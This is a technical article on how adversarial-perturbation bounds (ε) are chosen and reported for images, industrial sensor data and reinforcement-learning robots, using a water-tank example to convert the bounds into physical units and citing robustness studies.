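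Researchers working on certified robustness adopted and extended these MNIST bounds. Others had already reported proofs at 0.1 and 0.3 when Gowal and colleagues introduced their version of interval training in 2018. Gowal and colleagues trained networks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested them at bounds up to 0.45, which made the whole range look like a natural scale for MNIST.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports newer results at some of the same bounds. Its method trains a network both to keep its interval bounds tight and to give the same answers on attacked images as an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives on clean ones.

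| Images | ε | Proved accuracy, 2018 | Proved accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.77% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 95.52% | – |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.95% | 93.98% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.12% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 (0.008) | 50.02% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 32.04% | 35.84% |

Melis and colleagues describe MNIST performance as saturated. At ε = 0.3, their network withstands strong attacks on 94.64% of images and is proven robust on 93.98%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The teacher withstood attacks on nearly as many images (93.83%), but the verification software could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

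Progress on photographs has been much slower. At 8/255, a specialised type of network reaches a proved accuracy of 40.39%, far below the MNIST results at a bound ten times larger. On a harder collection of small photographs, with a bound of only 1/255, the best proved accuracy that Melis and colleagues report is 28.19%.

The distance between classes explains part of the gap. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives the infinity-norm distance from a training image to the nearest image of a different class as about 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. Boxes around two images overlap once ε exceeds half the distance between them. For images 0.737 apart, that limit is about 0.37. A classifier can therefore label every point in both boxes correctly at ε = 0.3 but not at 0.4, where some points would need two different labels. For images 0.212 apart, the limit is about 0.11.

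A tester could make the same calculation for sensor data before choosing ε. It gives no usable bound for the tank's alarm, because levels on either side of 4.5 m can be almost identical.

### Whether people still see the same digit

A robustness test counts every changed answer inside the box as an error, so it assumes the correct answer is the same everywhere in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues said that people could still read MNIST digits at 0.25. Later researchers checked larger bounds by looking for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are altered inputs whose correct label has changed but the model's answer has not.

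*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a pair of images that a person reads as two different digits but that become identical once every pixel is rounded at 0.5. A classifier that rounds its input has to give both the same label. At the extreme, a classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, even though no perturbation can change that answer.

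Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues ran the larger study, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each of 100 digits, a program searched the training images for the closest example of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then moved the original towards it as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

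| ε | Altered by | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All of the people gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so they were not careless. The researcher was trying to alter the digits when making changes by hand, so the high figure for those changes at 0.4 doesn't mean that most changes of that size alter a digit. But a certificate covers every change in the box, including the hand-made ones.

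Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificate, but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the hand-made images it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was correct, but the network was wrong because it kept a label that no longer fitted the image. A detector certified against changes of half a metre would miss the slow drift in the tank's level for the same reason.

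Robust training made the problem worse. Among the images that people relabelled at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues' network never did. Tramèr and colleagues found that this kind of error increased somewhat even in networks trained at bounds below 0.1. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the error, but those networks still did worse than an undefended one when the training bound was large.

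They suggest that such networks can score well because MNIST is unusually tidy. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and it remains useful under perturbations of 0.4, but it would presumably be a poor clue for handwriting in general. Likewise, a detector trained on a few quiet days at a plant could learn a shortcut that is robust but irrelevant, and ordinary test data from the same days would not reveal it.

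Switching to a better distance is difficult. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which inputs with the same correct label are always closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. The proof covers any distance measure, including the time-warping measures that some researchers prefer for sensor data.

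### The spread to sensor data

The clearest written link between image research and time series is in Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. They attacked a deep network on all 85 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection for time-series classification covering subjects from food analysis to electricity demand. They set ε = 0.1 "heuristically", following Goodfellow and colleagues and a second paper on image attacks. They kept the defaults of the CleverHans attack library for the other settings of their iterative attack.

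FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by an average of 43.2%, and the iterative attack, a close relative of PGD, reduced it by 56.89%. On one dataset of meat samples, accuracy fell from 80% to 21%. Another attack caused the network to classify Robusta coffee as the more expensive Arabica. Short series were harder to attack, as the linear calculation predicts. A dataset with only 24 values per series was the second hardest.

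These results show that the networks were fragile, but the citation doesn't justify the bound. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 without giving a reason, and there it was a fifth of a standard deviation. For a z-scored series, it is a tenth of a standard deviation. The documented source of the time-series bound is therefore a value used for photographs, not the 0.25 that the same paper used for MNIST.

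Other work on sensors and telemetry uses a wide spread of bounds.

| Source | Data | ε | Basis for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 85 time-series datasets | 0.1 | Heuristic, after two papers on images |
| *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack* | Sensor networks | 0.1 of each sensor's range | Smaller changes count as imperceptible |
| *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* | Network traffic | 0.01 to 0.50 of each feature's range | A series of values |
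| *RobustRLlib* | Robot control | 0.05 to 0.15 on normalised observations | A series of values |
| Wong and colleagues | Fuel injection | 0.01 and 0.001 of each sensor's range | Noise observed in the sensors |

The range may have come from MNIST, most plausibly where researchers min–max scale their data. The readings then run from 0 to 1, as MNIST pixels do, so a bound of 0.3 looks like the same test. Software may also spread image bounds, since a tester who leaves ε at its default uses a value that someone else chose, possibly for images. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences. Researchers could also have chosen values such as 0.1 and 0.3 independently, because they are round numbers that anyone testing a series of bounds is likely to include.

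Only the fuel-sensor study in the table derives its bounds from measurements of the instruments. Its two bounds are the smallest in the table, though the lowest value in the network-traffic tests equals the larger one. The claim that changes below 0.1 are imperceptible has a weaker basis and is doubtful even for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255, slightly less than 0.1, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and another in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain.

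## What bounds of 0.1 to 0.4 allow in physical units

On an MNIST digit, a bound of 0.3 lets each pixel change by roughly a third of the range from blank paper to ink. An operator who reads that a detector withstands changes of 0.3 in a tank's level has to convert 0.3 into metres, and the conversion depends on how the researchers scaled the data.

### The conversion formulas

Any constant that the scaling subtracts cancels out of a perturbation, so only the divisor matters.

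| Scaling | Largest change in original units |
|---|---|
| Min–max, from 0 to 1 | ε(max − min) |
| Min–max, from −1 to 1 | ε(max − min) / 2 |
| Z-scoring | εσ |

The second row is half the first because the same physical range covers two scaled units instead of one. For the water tank, with a level range of 5 m and an inflow range of 100 m³/h, the formulas give these limits:

| ε | Level, 0 to 1 | Level, −1 to 1 | Level, z-scored | Inflow, 0 to 1 | Inflow, −1 to 1 | Inflow, z-scored |
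|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.04 m | 10 m³/h | 5 m³/h | 0.8 m³/h |
| 0.2 | 1.0 m | 0.50 m | 0.08 m | 20 m³/h | 10 m³/h | 1.6 m³/h |
| 0.3 | 1.5 m | 0.75 m | 0.12 m | 30 m³/h | 15 m³/h | 2.4 m³/h |
| 0.4 | 2.0 m | 1.00 m | 0.16 m | 40 m³/h | 20 m³/h | 3.2 m³/h |

Half a metre in this tank is 25 m³ of water, which takes 25 minutes to flow in at 60 m³/h. At ε = 0.4, an attacker who alters the level reading can hide 100 m³, or 40% of the tank's capacity, if the data is min–max scaled, but only 8 m³ if it is z-scored.

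At the same ε, z-scoring permits at most half the physical change that min–max scaling does if both use the same data, because a channel's standard deviation can't exceed half its range. For the tank, z-scoring permits 8% of the change that min–max scaling does.

The standard deviation also depends on what happened during the recording. If engineers record the tank during a quiet week, when the level has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 1 cm instead of 4 cm. *CITADEL* reports that ε = 0.10 lets an attacker change the magnitude of its radio measurements by at most 1 dB and their phase by at most 10°, which implies standard deviations of up to about 10 dB and 100°. It also says that larger changes would exceed the observed variability of the radio channel. That claim is hard to reconcile with a bound of a tenth of a standard deviation. The training data may include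 jammed signals, which would make the standard deviation much larger than the variation in normal traffic.

Describing ε in words can make it sound smaller than it is. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, Liu (2025) tests a model that questions patients and predicts whether they will die within four years. The features run from −1 to 1, so bounds of 0.1 to 0.3, which Liu describes as minor measurement errors or natural physiological variations, are 5% to 15% of each feature's range. If the recorded ages ran from 20 to 80, a bound of 0.1 would allow errors of up to three years, and 0.3 up to nine. The strongest attack changed 36.5% of predictions even at 0.1, so whether 0.1 really is a minor error matters a good deal when judging the model.

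### Comparison with real instruments

The tank's level sensor is accurate to 5 mm, which is modest by industrial standards. A data sheet from Rosemount (2025) lists an accuracy of ±2 mm for the standard version of a radar level gauge and ±1 mm for the best version. Emerson's *Rosemount 5408 and 5408:SIS Level Transmitters* (2023) lists the same figures for another model. ABB states a maximum error of 0.2% of the measured value for an electromagnetic flowmeter, or 0.12 m³/h at a flow of 60 m³/h.

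The next table shows the ratio of the permitted change to each instrument's error if that instrument were installed on the tank.

| Instrument | Accuracy | ε = 0.1, min–max | ε = 0.4, min–max | ε = 0.1, z-scored | ε = 0.4, z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank's own level sensor | 5 mm | 100 | 400 | 8 | 32 |
| Radar gauge, standard | 2 mm | 250 | 1,000 | 20 | 80 |
| Radar gauge, best | 1 mm | 500 | 2,000 | 40 | 160 |
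| Tank's own flow sensor | 0.5 m³/h | 20 | 80 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| ABB flowmeter at 60 m³/h | 0.12 m³/h | 83 | 333 | 6.7 | 27 |

Manufacturers determine these accuracies under favourable conditions. Rosemount's reference target is a stationary metal plate at 15 to 25 °C, and the data sheet specifies another millimetre of error for every 10 degrees of temperature change. Foam and turbulence can increase the error further. But even if the standard gauge's error were ten times larger in the field, half a metre would still be 25 times that error.

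Under min–max scaling, none of the bounds from 0.1 to 0.4 corresponds to ordinary measurement error on this tank. The results under z-scoring are more mixed. At ε = 0.1, the inflow can change by 0.8 m³/h, which is close to the sensor's possible error of 0.5 m³/h.

A box is also the wrong shape for some instruments, such as the flowmeter. The flowmeter's error is proportional to the flow, so it is ten times larger at 100 m³/h than at 10 m³/h, but the box allows the same change at both.

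### How far apart two states must be

Large bounds create a problem that better training can't solve. Suppose two true states of a system have scaled readings a and b and require different answers. An attacker can make the states look identical if some false reading x′ is within ε of both a and b on every channel.

If a and b differ by at most 2ε on every channel, their midpoint (a + b)/2 is such a reading. The model then receives the same input in both states and has to give the same answer. If they differ by more than 2ε on some channel i, no such reading exists, because it would have to satisfy

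|aᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ |aᵢ − x′ᵢ| + |x′ᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ 2ε

Two states can be told apart under every allowed perturbation only if they differ by more than 2ε on at least one channel. In that case, the right state is always the one whose value on that channel is on the same side of the midpoint as the reading.

Two readings can be perturbed to the same value if they are no more than 2ε apart. Under min–max scaling, that distance is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the channel's full range for ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A channel can therefore reliably convey at most five values at ε = 0.1 (for example 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and only two at 0.3 or 0.4.

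| ε | Levels must differ by more than (min–max) | Distinct levels (min–max) | Levels must differ by more than (z-scored) | Distinct levels (z-scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 m | 5 | 0.08 m | 63 |
| 0.2 | 2 m | 3 | 0.16 m | 32 |
| 0.3 | 3 m | 2 | 0.24 m | 21 |
| 0.4 | 4 m | 2 | 0.32 m | 16 |

At ε = 0.3 with min–max scaling, an attacker can make a half-full tank indistinguishable from either an empty or a full one.

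A designer can still choose which errors to accept. Suppose the tank's alarm must sound whenever the true level is 4.5 m or more. With min–max scaling and ε = 0.1, a true level of 4.5 m can produce a reading of 4.0 m, so the alarm has to sound at any reading of 4.0 m or above. A true level of 3.5 m can also produce that reading and cause a false alarm. At ε = 0.4, the alarm has to sound at any reading of 2.5 m or above, and false alarms become possible once the true level reaches 0.5 m. With z-scoring and ε = 0.1, they are possible only once the true level reaches 4.42 m.

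A longer history doesn't necessarily help distinguish two water levels. If two tanks with no inflow and their pumps off stand at 3.6 m and 4.6 m for an hour, an attacker can report 4.1 m for both throughout. Every reading is then within 0.5 m of the truth, and the two recordings are identical. Averaging sixty readings reduces random errors, but here every reading for a given tank is off by the same 0.5 m. Another channel helps only if its values for the two tanks differ by more than 2ε, as the pump channel's would if one pump were running.

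Falsifying the readings doesn't change the water level. The second tank is still at 4.6 m and still needs an alarm, whereas altering an MNIST digit's pixels can turn it into a different digit. Past the 2ε limit, the model fails because the readings no longer contain the information it needs, and no architecture or training method can recover that information. An engineer would have to add a measurement that the attacker can't alter, such as a separately wired float switch.

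### How much failure is unavoidable

A tester can calculate an upper limit on robust accuracy before testing any model. Suppose a test set has 100 normal states and 100 alarm states. The tester pairs normal states with alarm states that differ from them by at most 2ε on every channel, using no state twice. Every classifier must fail on at least one member of each pair, so if there are 30 pairs, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 85%. A higher measured score would mean the attack had missed some failures.

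In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji (2019) extends this kind of calculation to whole probability distributions. The optimal way of transporting one class's distribution onto the other's, under a suitable cost function, determines the lowest error any classifier can achieve against the attacker. Bhagoji uses the result to compare robustly trained networks with the theoretical optimum on MNIST and other image sets. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) develops lower bounds for other measures of error, including the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train classifiers.

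*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust to perturbations of size r. Finding it may take a lot of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) assumes that a classifier robust to infinity-norm changes of δ exists, for inputs with d values between 0 and 1. Copying the label of the nearest training example then gives an average robust accuracy of 99% at a bound of δ/2, given about 37 × (1/δ)ᵈ training examples. With δ = 0.1, that is 37,000 examples for a single reading of the tank's three channels and 37 × 10¹⁸⁰ for an hour of readings. A good model may need far fewer, but the guarantee is of no practical use for an hour of data.

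Engineers also can't rely on the distance between classes to choose a training bound. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the training bound with the best overall accuracy was about twice the bound based on class separation for a simple two-dimensional data set, but less than a fifth of it for CIFAR-10.

### Outliers and heavy tails

Min–max scaling sets its range from the lowest and highest readings in the recording, so one bad value can change what ε permits in physical units. Suppose a corrupted record puts the tank's level at 50 m. The range grows tenfold, all genuine levels fall in the bottom tenth of the scale, and ε = 0.1 now permits a change of 5 m. A perturbation within the published bound of 0.1 can then make a full tank read as empty.

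Z-scoring is less sensitive to this. A week of readings at one-minute intervals contains 10,080 values. If the average level is 3 m, adding one reading of 50 m raises the standard deviation from 0.40 m to about 0.62 m, and the change permitted at ε = 0.1 rises from 4 cm to 6 cm.

Engineers can avoid the problem by scaling with the tank's known height instead of the recorded extremes. They shouldn't scale with the instrument's limits. Rosemount's gauge can measure up to 30 m, so ε = 0.1 would be 3 m.

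Network data are a harder case because their extreme values are often genuine. Suppose most connections in a recording contain fewer than 100 packets but one large download contains 200,000. After min–max scaling, ε = 0.1 allows a change of about 20,000 packets, which is enough to make almost any connection's packet count match almost any other's.

Taking logarithms first makes the bound more reasonable. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* does this with CIC-IDS2017, a public network traffic dataset. A step of ε then multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where x is the original value and σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. The paper gives the multipliers for the 42 features its attacker can modify. The last column shows how the median multiplier would change a count of 100.

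| ε | Median multiplier | Middle half of the features | A count of 100 can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.18 | – | 85 to 118 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 52 to 191 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.4 to 13 | 19 to 504 |

By the same formula, ε = 0.4 multiplies a typical feature by about 3.6. The raw data vary widely, with one standard deviation corresponding to a factor of about 25. The paper considers bounds up to 0.2 plausible for an attacker who controls how fast their own machine sends data and how large its packets are, and uses 0.5 only as a stress test.

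### On/off channels

Critics of the bound point out that, for an on/off channel such as the pump, it allows impossible fractional values but rules out a complete switch. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) excluded fractional values when they attacked detectors for the SWaT testbed, because an on/off sensor "can't accept any other value".

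Rounding the altered readings removes the impossible values, but it also returns every pump reading to its true state, so the test includes no tampering with the pump channel. Z-scoring doesn't help, because it puts the two states at least 2 units apart. That minimum occurs when the pump runs half the time and the standard deviation is 0.5. For a standby pump that runs 1% of the time, the states are about 10 units apart. A tester who wants to include false pump states has to allow complete switches separately, for example by limiting how many readings the attacker can flip.

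Impossible combinations are a related problem. A network connection that uses UDP, for instance, can't carry TCP control flags. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke rules of this kind in network-intrusion and phishing data. Enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

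They learned the rules from recorded data with an algorithm that starts from every possible rule and deletes those that any observation contradicts. Suppose the tank's pump has a valve that can be open or closed. There are four candidate rules of the form "at least one of these two statements is true":

- the pump is on, or the valve is open
- the pump is on, or the valve is closed
- the pump is off, or the valve is open
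- the pump is off, or the valve is closed

An observation with the pump off and the valve closed contradicts the first rule, and one with the pump on and the valve open contradicts the last. The remaining two rules together require the valve to be open exactly when the pump is on. The method depends on a complete recording. If engineers sometimes open the valve for maintenance with the pump off, but never did so during the recording, the learned rules will wrongly exclude that state.

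### Clipping at the ends of the scale

Testers often clip altered readings to the range from 0 to 1, which removes any part of the allowed interval outside that range. A tank at 4.75 m has a scaled level of 0.95. With ε = 0.4, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.35, and clipping shortens it to 0.55 to 1. If true levels are spread evenly over the range, the average share of the interval left after clipping is 1 − ε/2, or 95% at ε = 0.1 and 80% at ε = 0.4. For a completely full or empty tank, the share is half.

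Clipping perturbed readings to the valid range removes little of the danger. It prevents an impossibly high reading from a nearly full tank, but an attacker can still lower the reading and keep the alarm from sounding. The 2ε limit stays the same because the midpoint between two valid readings is also within that range.

Real instruments can also send values beyond their nominal range. Rosemount's gauge sends its measurement as a current, from 4 mA at the bottom of the configured range to 20 mA at the top. The current keeps rising with the level up to 20.8 mA, which is 105% of the range, or 5.25 m for the tank. On its standard setting, the gauge sends at least 21.75 mA, or about 111%, if it detects an internal fault. Clipping at 1 gives an overfull tank and a faulty gauge the same reading as a full tank.

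Genuine readings can also fall outside the range. Kravchik and Shabtai found that many SWaT channels behave very differently in the training and test recordings. If a channel goes above its training maximum during the test, clipping alters a true reading before the attacker changes it.

### An hour at a corner of the box

The total size of an FGSM perturbation depends on how many values the model reads. If all 180 values in an hour of tank data move by 0.1, the L2 norm is

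0.1 × √180 ≈ 1.34

Changing one level reading from empty to full has an L2 norm of only 1. The square of a perturbation's L2 norm is therefore the number of full-range changes that would have the same L2 norm.

| ε | L2 norm | Equivalent number of full-range changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.68 | 7.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.02 | 16.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.37 | 28.8 |

The tank's sensors would produce much smaller errors. If all 60 level readings were wrong by 5 mm and all 60 inflow readings by 0.5 m³/h, the L2 norm of the error would be about 0.04. An attack that changes only those 120 readings, each by 0.1, has an L2 norm of 1.10, roughly 28 times as large.

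A replay attack that reports an old level of 1.0 m for an hour while the tank stands at 4.5 m has an L2 norm of 5.42. This is almost the same as the norm at a corner of the ε = 0.4 box, but the box excludes the replay.

### What a paper needs to report

To interpret ε, a reader needs to know how the data were scaled and what, if anything, the attack software does afterwards. For the tank, a complete description would fit in a short table.

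| Detail | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Scaling and the source of its constants | Min–max, using the tank's height of 5 m and the flow sensor's range of 100 m³/h |
| Largest change in physical units | 0.5 m and 10 m³/h at ε = 0.1 |
| Instrument accuracy | 5 mm and 0.5 m³/h |
| On/off channels and clipping | Pump kept at its true value; level clipped to 0 to 5 m |
| Starting point of the perturbation | The true reading |
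| Best possible robust accuracy | 85%, from 30 conflicting pairs among 200 states |

Some papers give their limits in physical units. *CITADEL* gives its formula and the resulting limits in decibels and degrees. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* lists the physical range its attack can reach for each type of input, next to the plant's operating range. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* sets its limits in the units of the raw signal and derives them from the noise in the electronics.

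Kravchik and Shabtai began with recorded attacks in which someone had already falsified a sensor's readings, then searched for further changes that would hide the attack from the detector while preserving its physical effect. When they limited these further changes to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, every attempt failed. But they measured this limit from the falsified reading, which could already be far from the true one, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who has to stay within 0.05 of the true reading.

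Expressing a change in physical units also doesn't show that an attacker could produce it. Blakely specifies a permitted range for each channel and warns that a disturbance within that range may be physically unattainable or have no effect on the process.

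## Whether one bound can serve every channel

Testing with one ε for all channels treats equal changes on the normalised scale as equally dangerous. Converting ε into metres or degrees shows the size of a change but not the harm it does. Recent experiments that measured the harm for each channel separately found large differences.

### Eleven channels of one robot

Chen and colleagues trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm with no special protection against false readings. They then added a constant offset to only one of the policy's eleven inputs. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper* documentation, the robot earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and an episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. With correct readings, the policy earned an average reward of 3,547.9. The table shows its average reward over 20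 episodes for each offset.

| Altered channel | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 3,282.5 | 2,169.2 | 1,501.0 | 1,093.8 |
| Torso angle | 3,580.5 | 3,575.7 | 3,468.9 | 3,583.8 |
| Thigh angle | 3,486.3 | 3,440.7 | 2,918.6 | 2,172.6 |
| Leg angle | 3,497.9 | 3,540.5 | 3,153.6 | 3,098.3 |
| Foot angle | 3,499.9 | 3,294.4 | 2,632.2 | 2,539.1 |
| Forward velocity | 3,490.9 | 3,245.6 | 3,217.5 | 2,399.4 |
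| Vertical velocity | 3,435.4 | 3,035.1 | 1,967.7 | 994.7 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,475.6 | 3,395.5 | 1,627.0 | 414.6 |
| Thigh angular velocity | 3,579.6 | 3,484.2 | 3,373.2 | 2,895.7 |
| Leg angular velocity | 3,561.0 | 3,472.8 | 3,342.9 | 2,896.6 |
| Foot angular velocity | 3,580.4 | 2,966.1 | 2,523.7 | 1,744.4 |

An offset of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity reduced the policy's reward by 88%, while the same offset in the torso's angle did not reduce it at all. The small gains over the clean result are probably due to chance. The assumption of equal threat is much more accurate at 0.1, where no channel's offset reduced the reward by more than 7.5%.

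The ranking of channels by fragility also changes with the size of the offset. Torso height was the most fragile channel up to 0.3. Angular velocity caused only a 4% loss at 0.2 but was the most fragile channel at 0.4. If an engineer gave each channel a different bound to equalise the damage at 0.2, the damage would be unequal again at 0.4.

Attacks that change all the channels together can do far more harm than these single offsets suggest. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), an ordinary PPO policy for Hopper earned about 3,168 with correct readings and 2,915 when random noise moved every reading by up to 0.075. Under the strongest attack within the same bound, it earned 734, a loss of 77%. That is more than Chen and colleagues' policy lost from an offset of 0.4 on any channel except angular velocity. The comparison is rough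 because the two policies came from different training runs.

### Raw readings or normalised ones

Chen and colleagues don't state whether they added the offsets to raw or normalised readings. If the readings were raw, nobody would expect an offset of 0.4 to be equally harmful in every channel, because Hopper's channels are in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. If they were normalised, the table shows that normalising does not make equal changes equally harmful.

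Chen and colleagues probably normalised the states before applying the bound. They built on the published code for SA-PPO and two related algorithms, and the only changes they list concern an extra network and reward scaling. The 2020 paper that introduced SA-PPO specifies that, for simulated robots of this kind, the infinity norm "is applied on normalized state representations".

The robot's physical limits support the same conclusion. Gymnasium ends an episode when the torso leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11°) in either direction. A raw offset of 0.4 radians would make an upright robot appear to lean at twice that limit. Such an angle would rarely have occurred in training, so it would be surprising if the policy performed as well as before. If the normalisation was z-scoring, the offset was much smaller. The standard deviation of an angle that stays between −0.2 and 0.2 radians can't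 exceed 0.2, so an offset of 0.4 standard deviations is at most 0.08 radians, or less than 5°.

Z-scoring does not make one bound an equal threat on every channel. A standard deviation measures how much a channel normally varies, and a policy may rely heavily on a channel that varies little.

### The same ε on different policies

Chen and colleagues also attacked policies trained with PPO and with three algorithms designed for robustness, under an ordinary infinity-norm bound. SA-PPO penalises a policy if its actions vary much within a box around each state, ATLA-PPO trains the policy against a learned attacker, and WocaR-PPO takes an estimate of the worst case into account.

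The table shows the largest loss that any of four attacks caused on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Losses are measured in discounted return, where each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before.

| Policy | Return without attack | Loss, ε = 0.05 | Loss, ε = 0.10 | Loss, ε = 0.15 | Loss, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 84.8 | 253.5 | 321.2 | 399.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 11.6 |
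| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 32.6 | 102.0 | 171.9 | 259.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 30.5 | 44.4 |

At ε = 0.2, PPO lost 95% of its return and SA-PPO lost 3%. Chen and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the bound because ε doesn't indicate how much damage to expect. But a robustness test is supposed to give different results for robust and fragile policies. The single-channel results are better evidence against a uniform bound.

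More seriously, the choice of ε can decide which policy looks better. On Hopper, ATLA-PPO lost 103.0 at ε = 0.15, while WocaR-PPO lost only 25.7. At ε = 0.20, ATLA-PPO lost 136.8 and WocaR-PPO lost 151.7, a reversal that results published for a single ε would not have shown.

Researchers already adjust ε by hand for each robot. The paper that introduced SA-PPO used bounds from 0.05 for Walker2d, a walking robot, to 1.5 for Reacher, a robot arm. In *ATLA robust RL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tell users of their attack code that different environments need different values of ε. The defence also matters, since *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defences based on diffusion models, which generate realistic data, can withstand norm-bounded attacks even when ε is large.

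### Widths derived from a tolerated loss

Chen and colleagues propose replacing ε with a limit on the damage. A tester chooses β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return, and an algorithm works out how far each reading may move. The result is a box with a separate width rᵢ for each channel, recalculated at every state x:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ rᵢ(x) for every i

They look for the largest such box that keeps the loss within the tolerance. If J(π) is the policy's return with true readings and J(π′) its return with false ones, the problem is

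maximise the average of r₁(x) + … + rₙ(x)

subject to J(π) − J(π′) ≤ β for every attack inside the box

The average covers the states that the policy visits when nobody attacks it.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic robot, because the loss depends on which states the robot reaches under attack, and those depend on the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore use the states from undisturbed runs and add a penalty, with weight α, for attacks that greatly change the policy's choice of actions, because large changes are the most likely to take the robot to states it never reached in those runs.

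They then approximate the penalised loss at each state by a quadratic function of the perturbation δ:

½ δᵀHδ − gᵀδ

The vector g gives the slope for each channel. The matrix H gives the curvature, including terms for pairs of channels that change together. To get a simple formula, Chen and colleagues replace H with a diagonal matrix M that never underestimates the quadratic term. Each diagonal entry Mᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in one column of H, plus a small constant. The widths are then

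rᵢ(x) = (κ − |gᵢ(x)|) / Mᵢ(x)

where κ is a single number that grows with β. If κ is 0.5 and two channels both have a slope of 0.1, a channel with M = 2 gets a width of 0.2 and one with M = 8 gets 0.05. The formula applies only while every width stays between zero and a fixed maximum.

Replacing H with M makes the box conservative for channels that move together. Suppose H is a 2×2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.9 elsewhere. Moving both channels by d in the same direction adds 0.1d² to the estimated loss, while moving them in opposite directions adds 1.9d². With M, both movements add 1.9d², so the algorithm limits a nearly harmless combination as strictly as a harmful one. Chen and colleagues leave correlation between channels for future work.

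### How often the tolerance held

Chen and colleagues tried four tolerances on three robots and four kinds of policy, for 48 combinations. The worst observed loss stayed within β in 37 of them (77%) and within 1.25β in 41 (85%).

| Tolerated loss, β | Combinations within β | Largest loss observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 of 12 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 11 of 12 | 14.9 |
| 20 | 10 of 12 | 60.5 |
| 40 | 7 of 12 | 128.3 |

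Seven of the eleven failures were on Walker2d. A quadratic approximation should work best for small changes, which may explain why the method did worst at β = 40.

Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the loss can exceed β, but it is far too loose to be useful. With their discounting and a penalty weight of α = 0.15, the limit is about 3.3 million times the square of the largest advantage, where an action's advantage is the difference between its value and the average value of the policy's actions in the same state. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

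The results depend heavily on α, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each robot and policy using information from undisturbed runs. For WocaR-PPO on Hopper with β = 40, the loss was 189.0 at α = 0.15 but 21.7 at α = 0.2. One warning sign of a bad choice is that many widths reach the permitted maximum, as 4.0% did at α = 0.15 and 1.1% at α = 0.2. A tester therefore has to calibrate α instead of choosing ε.

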